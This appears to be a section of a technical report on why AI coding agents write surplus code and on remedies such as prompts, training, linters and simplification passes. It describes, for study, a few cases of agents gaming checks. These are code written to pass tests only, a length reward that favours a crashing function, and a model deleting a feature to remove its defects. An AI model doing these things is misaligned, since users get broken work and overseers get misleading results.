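With caching, rereading the code in one later session costs about as much as writing it did. After 100 sessions, rereading accounts for nearly all of the total, which is still only about $25. That pays for 15 minutes of a developer's time at $100 an hour, hardly enough to review 1,000 lines. Surplus code therefore probably costs more in people's time than in tokens, unless agents reread it thousands of times or nobody reviews it.

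The example assumes that every session opens all the surplus code. In practice, agents search for relevant files and open only some of them, so an unused class in a separate file may cost almost nothing. A bloated function that many tasks involve costs more. If someone removes comments before the code enters the project, the only inference cost is for generating them and any rereading in the same session.

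A needless line takes as much effort to read as a needed one of the same length. This may be why, in SlopCodeBench, the cost of a checkpoint was much more closely related to a program's length than to its share of duplicated lines.

### Do agents make complexity cheap?

These low prices support an objection to the complaint about surplus code, which is that it matters less whether people find code simple if agents do most of the maintenance. Programmers value simple code because people read slowly and can keep only a few things in mind. An agent can read 1,000 lines for five cents the first time and for less than a cent after that, at the assumed cache price, and can rewrite them for 25 cents. METR's researchers also expect that maintainers' standards may shift as agents write and review more code.

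In CodeThread, agents' failures had no clear connection with the length or complexity of the code they started from. METR found GPT-5's code quality substantially weaker than that of Anthropic's models, yet in CodeThread, GPT-5 did as well on its own code as on human code, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 did worse on its own code than on human code. The two studies used different tasks, but they suggest that code a maintainer dislikes isn't always hard for an agent to extend.

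Other results from CodeThread weaken the argument. Three of the four models did worse on their own code, so at least some faults in agents' code make work harder for agents too. A fallback like the one in `stars` takes only a few tokens to read, but it hides information that the next agent needs, and cheaper tokens don't solve that problem.

An agent may also leave a fault in place even when fixing it would take little work. In the 262 cases the researchers examined, the agent left the original difference unchanged 86% of the time while making its second change. Nobody had asked it to clean up the code, but maintenance requests in real projects often don't include cleanup either. In the study by Ma and colleagues, agents also failed to reuse many of their own functions, even though they had opened the code of nearly all of them.

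CodeThread can't settle the question for needless classes and layers, because its first task gives agents little freedom to add them. A better test would start with working programs and add interfaces, options and duplicated rules without changing what the programs do. Agents and people would make the same changes to the plain and padded versions, and researchers would compare their success rates, time and token use. If people did worse on the padded versions but agents didn't, the argument would hold for projects that agents maintain alone.

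Most projects aren't in that position yet. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) describes a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, sponsored by a company that sells AI code review. In the survey, 47% said their organisations rely on agents to review code that the same agents wrote. But 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software, and only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human ones. People in these organisations still have to understand the code, and cheaper tokens don't help them read it faster.

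## Instructions, training and tools that reduce excess code

A developer can instruct or train a model to avoid surplus code, or use tools to remove it afterwards. Instructions are the easiest option and can reduce surplus a lot, but models sometimes solve fewer tasks with them, and agents' code usually still gets worse as the agents extend it. Training has worked well for small repairs, though mostly on small models. Tools can remove only the surplus code they detect.

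### Anthropic's advice on over-engineering

According to Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 tend to create extra files, add unnecessary abstractions and build in flexibility that nobody requested. Anthropic offers a sample prompt to counter this, with rules on four subjects. The table applies these rules to the long averaging program in the shop example.

| Subject | Rule | What it would remove |
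|---|---|---|
| Scope | Add no features or settings beyond the request | The `decimals` option |
| Documentation | Comment only where the logic isn't self-evident | Every comment |
| Defensive code | Check data only where it enters the system, and don't handle impossible failures | The type checks and the error handler |
| Abstractions | Create no helpers or abstractions for one-time operations | `AverageCalculator` and `MeanCalculator` |

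The rules don't cover duplication, and the last one could even encourage it. When an agent writes the shop's product page, excluding ratings from banned accounts looks like a one-time operation, so the agent doesn't put it in a function that the newsletter code could later reuse.

Another sample prompt on the same page could have the opposite effect. It is meant to stop models from writing code that works only for the tests, and it ends with a request for a solution that is "robust, maintainable, and extendable". The word "robust" could lead a model to add guards, and "extendable" could lead it to add interfaces. Anthropic gives no measurements of how either prompt changes the code.

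The advice may not suit newer models either. Anthropic tells developers to retest techniques it describes for one model before using them with another. Its newer models have separate guides, and those for Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5.5 still cover task scope.

### Why Claude Code dropped its rule against comments

Claude Code's system prompt, the standing instructions its model receives before any request, used to include the rule "default to writing no comments". Claude Code now tells the model to match the surrounding code's "comment density, naming, and idiom". Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (July 2026) explains why the company replaced the earlier rule.

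Anthropic describes the old rule as a compromise. Older models often wrote incorrect comments, so the company accepted a rule that was wrong for some users and some complex code. It believes newer models can decide for themselves when to comment. It also found that a single request could contain conflicting instructions from different places, such as "leave documentation as appropriate" and "DO NOT add comments", and the model had to work out which one to follow. Banning comments may also hurt performance, since some models solve fewer problems when they can't write them.

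The change was part of a larger cut, in which Anthropic removed over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for models such as Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5, with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations. This is weak evidence that newer models don't need instructions about surplus code, because Anthropic doesn't say whether its evaluations measure needless comments or classes. In ParanoiaEval, Claude Opus 5 did unneeded work more often than any other model tested.

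Matching the surrounding code is a sensible default in a well-kept project, but it also preserves bad habits. If every line of the existing code has a comment describing what it does, an agent that follows this rule will add more such comments. The rule also doesn't help in an empty folder, where there is no code to match.

### Two prompts tested on SlopCodeBench

Orlanski and colleagues measured the effect of instructions by running three GPT models with two prompts about code quality, in addition to SlopCodeBench's standard prompt. The "anti-slop" prompt lists habits to avoid, including unusual defensive checks, variables used only once, comments a human wouldn't add, trivial wrappers and very large functions. The "plan-first" prompt includes most of the same list, plus instructions to plan, write a simple solution, make it correct and then refactor it.

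| Model | Prompt | Checkpoints solved | Erosion score | Verbosity score | Cost per checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.3 Codex | Standard | 11.2% | 0.64 | 0.46 | $0.66 |
| GPT 5.3 Codex | Anti-slop | 11.2% | 0.42 | 0.31 | $0.73 |
| GPT 5.3 Codex | Plan-first | 8.2% | 0.55 | 0.40 | $0.68 |
| GPT 5.4 | Standard | 10.7% | 0.51 | 0.33 | $0.72 |
| GPT 5.4 | Anti-slop | 9.2% | 0.28 | 0.24 | $0.90 |
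| GPT 5.4 | Plan-first | 9.7% | 0.39 | 0.30 | $0.83 |
| GPT 5.5 | Standard | 14.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 | $1.51 |
| GPT 5.5 | Anti-slop | 9.2% | 0.21 | 0.21 | $1.68 |
| GPT 5.5 | Plan-first | 8.2% | 0.29 | 0.25 | $1.61 |

The anti-slop prompt brought GPT 5.5's verbosity score close to the average for human projects, 0.19, and its erosion score well below their average of 0.34. Part of the improvement may come from overlap between the prompt and the scores, since the prompt warns against very large functions and the erosion score measures them.

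GPT 5.5 also solved fewer checkpoints with this prompt, 18 of 196 instead of 29. The size of the drop is uncertain, because one early mistake can make several later checkpoints fail. When the researchers ignored the tests from earlier checkpoints, GPT 5.5's success rate fell by less, from 28.1% to 24.0%, and GPT 5.4's rose from 23.5% to 25.5%. Style instructions may lead an agent to make more mistakes, but these results don't show that they always do.

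The prompts improved the first version of the code more than they slowed its decline. Quality still worsened by an average of 1.3 percentage points per checkpoint, and only GPT 5.4 with the anti-slop prompt finished with better scores than it started with. This happened even though the agents received the instructions again at every checkpoint.

The wording of the anti-slop prompt may be part of the reason the code declined. From the second checkpoint on, the prompt also included the instruction to "focus only on adding in the new features", which discourages the agent from reorganising old code. But the plan-first prompt included an instruction to refactor every time, and code written with it declined too.

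### When quality instructions don't help

Kadam ran a controlled comparison of ten techniques on four models, including Claude Opus 5.5. Adding a general quality instruction to a single request increased the number of maintainability warnings from a code analyser in every model's code. It barely changed the code's complexity or a model judge's ratings.

The two studies differ in several ways that could explain this. The anti-slop prompt lists specific habits, while Kadam's instruction lists general qualities. Most of Kadam's tasks were single functions, which leave little room for needless structure. An analyser's warnings also cover many problems other than excess code. "Don't handle errors that can't occur" would probably work better than "write high-quality code", but neither study compared the two kinds of instruction directly.

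Many techniques call the model several times, for example to plan, criticise and revise. Kadam's main point is that researchers should compare these techniques with *best-of-n*, a simpler method that uses the same number of calls to generate several answers and keeps the one that scores best. Kadam scored the answers mainly with a code analyser.

Quality instructions, planning, self-criticism, a reviewer agent and retrieval of reference material each did no better than best-of-n with four calls in at least 13 of 16 comparisons. These comparisons used measures that played no part in selecting the best-of-n answer. In a broader test of 66 published techniques on one model, 22 did clearly worse than best-of-n on their main target and only one did clearly better, which chance could explain. When a study compares a technique with a single answer, any gain it finds may therefore come from the extra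 attempts.

### Asking for small edits

Instructions work better against over-editing. In a second condition of their bug-repair test, Zhu and colleagues added "but keep as much of the original code as possible" to the standard request.

The average excess edit distance fell from 0.195 to 0.131, or from about 20 unneeded token changes to 13 in a function of median length. The excess fell in all 50 combinations of model and reasoning setting. With reasoning turned on, GPT-5.5, one of the heavier over-editors, improved from 0.299 to 0.159. Claude Opus 4.7 already had little excess and barely changed.

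The share of bugs the models fixed also rose by 2.3 percentage points, so here the instruction improved correctness. The type of task probably explains the contrast with SlopCodeBench. When an otherwise working function contains one small mistake, nearly all of its code is correct and any unnecessary rewrite could break it, whereas a new program has no correct code to preserve.

With the instruction, models still made about two-thirds as many excess changes as they did without it. The researchers tested single repairs, so they can't say whether the benefit would build up over many changes to the same code.

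### Training models to make small edits

Zhu and colleagues also tried to make small edits the default. They used four methods to train Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on 4,141 programs with deliberately added bugs. They then tested it on 20 kinds of bug that were not in the training data. The last column shows how its score changed on LiveCodeBench, a test of general programming ability.

| Training method | Bugs fixed | Excess edit distance | LiveCodeBench |
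|---|---|---|---|
| Imitate the known minimal repairs | 45.8% | −0.008 | −14.9 points |
| Imitate the model's own smallest correct repairs | 78.0% | 0.107 | −6.9 points |
| Prefer its smallest correct repair to its largest | 78.7% | 0.092 | −4.6 points |
| Reinforcement learning with a penalty for excess edits | 78.2% | 0.050 | +0.6 points |

Imitating perfect repairs taught the model to reverse the bugs it had seen, but it could fix fewer than half of the new kinds. Its low excess is misleading, because the measure covers only successful repairs. Reinforcement learning gave the best overall result. A failed repair earned −0.2, and a correct repair with excess edit distance *e* earned

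reward = 0.1 − *e*

A correct repair with an excess of 0.1 earned 0, while one with an excess of 0.5 earned −0.4, less than a failed repair. The penalty is harsh, but it suits the task because every bug has a small repair. When the researchers rewarded only correctness, the model fixed 73.5% of the bugs, with an excess of 0.189.

In the study of silent forks, a reward for restraint failed, and most groups of attempts received identical rewards. A penalty that depends on edit size usually gives two correct attempts different rewards, so the model can learn from nearly every group.

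Training a small set of added weights, instead of the whole model, worked almost as well. Zhu and colleagues take this as a sign that minimal editing is mostly a preference and not a new skill. The trained 4B model also made smaller edits when fixing real bugs in Java, a language the training didn't include. It changed an average of 35.3 tokens per repair, down from 51.9. But it fixed only 7.0% of these bugs, compared with 7.4% before training, so this evidence comes from a few easy cases.

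When the researchers also penalised cognitive complexity, the model's repairs added more complexity (0.769 instead of 0.185), and the excess edit distance tripled. They suspect that the complexity score is too coarse to guide small repairs.

The method needs a reference repair to define *e*. For a new feature, nobody knows the smallest good change, so developers would need another way to measure excess code.

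### Training models to write shorter code

Code length is the obvious substitute because tokens are easy to count. In *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences*, Yin, Ni and colleagues (2025) collected correct solutions to 3,349 programming problems and paired the shortest with the longest for each problem. They used the pairs to train six small models with up to 7 billion parameters. They first fine-tuned the models to imitate the short solutions, then used direct preference optimization (DPO) to train them to prefer the short solution in each pair.

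Before training, 43.3% of Qwen2.5-Coder 7B's correct answers were shorter than the reference solution. Fine-tuning raised this to 94.9%, and adding DPO raised it to 97.7%. DPO alone raised it only to 49.7%. With both steps, all six models reached 93% or higher.

Training for brevity did not consistently reduce correctness. After both steps, Qwen 7B found a short, correct answer within five attempts for 18.2% of the test problems. Since nearly all its correct answers were short, it solved at most about 20.4% in total, slightly below the 20.8% it solved before training. Another model, Magicoder, improved from 16.0% to at least 18.6%. But Qwen solved 27.0% when trained for correctness instead, so training for brevity may miss some improvement in correctness that the same effort could have produced.

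An older method shortens code without training the model. *Planning with Large Language Models for Code Generation* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes a search algorithm that explores different ways to continue a program. It completes each candidate, runs it on some of the tests and uses the score to decide which continuations to explore next. Adding a length penalty to the score shortened the average program from 248 to 191 characters. The average share of tests passed fell only slightly, from 23.1% to 22.8%.

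The models were versions of GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, which are very weak by current standards. The search also took a lot of computation, generating up to 256 programs per problem in the main experiments. Still, the study shows that developers could balance code length against test results years before coding agents became common.

### How a reward for brevity can go wrong

Short code isn't always simple code. Suppose the shop wants 0.0 on the page of a product with no ratings, and a model considers three versions of the function:

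```python
# Separate check
def page_rating(ratings):
    if not ratings:
        return 0.0
    return sum(ratings) / len(ratings)

# Dense
def page_rating(ratings):
    return sum(ratings) / (len(ratings) or 1)

# No check
def page_rating(ratings):
    return sum(ratings) / len(ratings)
```

The dense version works because an empty list sums to 0 and `or 1` makes the program divide by 1 instead of 0. A reader has to work this out, while the separate check makes it obvious. In an invented example, a function that passes its tests scores 1 minus 0.01 per token, and one that fails scores 0.

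| Version | Tokens | Reward if a test uses an empty list | Reward if no test does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate check | 22 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Dense | 20 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| No check | 16 | 0 | 0.84 |

If no test covers the empty list, the version that crashes on it gets a higher reward. Adding the test fixes this, but the dense version still gets a higher reward than the clear one. A penalty on character count, like the one in the study by Zhang and colleagues, would also reward short, uninformative names.

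The results for conciseness training have the same weakness. Yin and colleagues counted an answer as concise if it was correct and had fewer tokens than the reference, so their results don't show whether a model removed a class or compressed an expression. A length penalty discourages duplication, needless classes and narrating comments because they take up tokens, but it also discourages useful checks and clear intermediate steps for the same reason.

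Rewards based on other quality scores can fail more dramatically. Kadam cites a study in which essentially empty output received a perfect maintainability index and had no detected code smells. Requiring the code to pass thorough tests rules out such extreme cases. Developers would also need a separate measure of readability to discourage dense code, preferably one checked against human ratings.

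### Stopping once the tests pass

Some tools leave the model unchanged and act on its output. *Babbling Suppression* (Solovyeva and Castor, 2026) addresses the text that models write after they have solved the problem, such as explanations, usage examples and alternative versions. As the model writes, a program checks the syntax of each complete function and runs the tests, and it stops the model if they all pass.

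They tried this with ten small models on two Python and two Java benchmarks. The average output got shorter in 35 of the 40 combinations, and energy use fell in 29, by up to 65%. For example, DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B's average answer on one Python benchmark fell from 983 tokens to 397, and the model still solved 65% of the problems. Accuracy didn't change significantly for any model.

The method saves little when the model rarely finds a correct answer, because nothing triggers the stop. On the hardest benchmark, where the models solved at most 20% of the problems, the extra checking increased energy use for most models. The method also requires tests that exist before the code does.

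Stopping early reduces inference costs but doesn't simplify the function. If a model writes the long averaging program, the tool will let the model finish and then accept the program. It will do the same with a function whose error handler happens to satisfy a weak test.

### Linters

A linter inspects code without running it and warns about suspicious patterns. A Python linter can warn about a class with only one public method or a handler that catches every exception. It would probably flag parts of the long averaging program, but it can't determine whether the shop wants rounded ratings.

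Kadam tested a loop in which the model received an analyser's warnings and revised its code, keeping a revision only if it passed the available tests. This reduced maintainability warnings per 1,000 lines by 61% to 64% across the four models. Yet for every model, a model judge rated the revised code lower than code from best-of-n sampling.

The effect on correctness depended on the benchmark. On HumanEval+, an older set of short problems, the loop lowered three models' success rates by 5 to 10 points compared with a single answer and raised the weakest model's by almost 4. On programming contests held after the models' training, it made no clear difference. But Claude Opus 5.5's success rate fell on longer repository tasks, so the losses weren't limited to old problems.

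More specific feedback may be more useful. When Chapados and colleagues gave agents reports on complex functions, most of the models split functions and also wrote fewer branches.

### A separate simplification pass

Once the code works, a developer can also run an agent whose only job is to remove what isn't needed. Unlike an agent told at the start to keep its code short, this one doesn't have to solve the problem at the same time. It can also see the whole result, and the tests can show whether a deletion broke anything. Anthropic suggests a small version of this, in which the model is told to delete its temporary files at the end of a task.

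There is no direct evidence on how well a full simplification pass works. The closest evidence is Kadam's test of self-criticism and reviewer agents, which generally did no better than best-of-n. But those techniques were meant to improve code quality in general and could add code as well as remove it.

An automatic pass could apply the deletion test, but if it relied only on the project's tests, it would also remove useful code that they don't cover. The agent or a person would therefore have to check each deletion against the requirements. A simplification pass can also delete too much, as when Claude Fable 5.1 removed defects by deleting the feature that contained them.

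The best time to run a simplification pass is probably just before review, when the current requirements are settled and nobody has yet spent time reading the surplus code. Running it after every change would remove shared structure that the next request needs, while running it only at the end would leave agents building on surplus code in the meantime.

### Which gains last

The remedies differ in what they reduce, and a gain on one task doesn't always carry over to the next.

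| Remedy | What it reduced | Effect on correctness | Does the gain last? |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of habits to avoid | Verbosity scores by about 30%, erosion scores by 34–58% | From no change to 5.6 points lower | Partly; scores start lower but usually keep rising |
| Request to preserve code | Excess edits by a third | 2.3 points higher | Tested only on single repairs |
| Reinforcement learning for small edits | Excess edits by about three-quarters, compared with rewarding only correctness | About 5 points higher | Carries over to new kinds of bug |
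| Training for conciseness | Tokens in correct answers | Small changes in both directions | Tested only on separate problems |
| Linter feedback | Warnings by more than 60% | Lower on some benchmarks, unchanged on others | Tested only on separate tasks |
| Stopping when tests pass | Text after the solution | No significant change | Has to run every time; the function stays the same |

For developers who use a commercial model, asking it to preserve existing code is the easiest choice for bug fixes, since this reduced excess code and improved correctness. For new code, a short list of specific habits is worth trying, but developers should check that the agent still solves as many tasks. Either instruction works only while it is in the prompt, and Anthropic's experience with comments shows that a rule written for one model can hinder the next.

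Switching to a better model may help as much as any of these techniques. Kadam found that, among thirteen recent models, the ones that solved more repository tasks had much lower erosion scores on SlopCodeBench (a correlation of −0.97). The comparison includes some weak models, which makes a strong correlation more likely, and it doesn't show that greater ability causes the lower scores.

Training is the most promising way to make a gain permanent, because the developer doesn't have to repeat an instruction. But the training experiments here ended after one answer per task. Researchers could test whether the gain lasts by running a model trained for small edits or concise code through SlopCodeBench, where it would have to extend its own programs. A model trained to change as little as possible might do badly there, because avoiding duplication often means reorganising code that already works,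 which its training would have discouraged.
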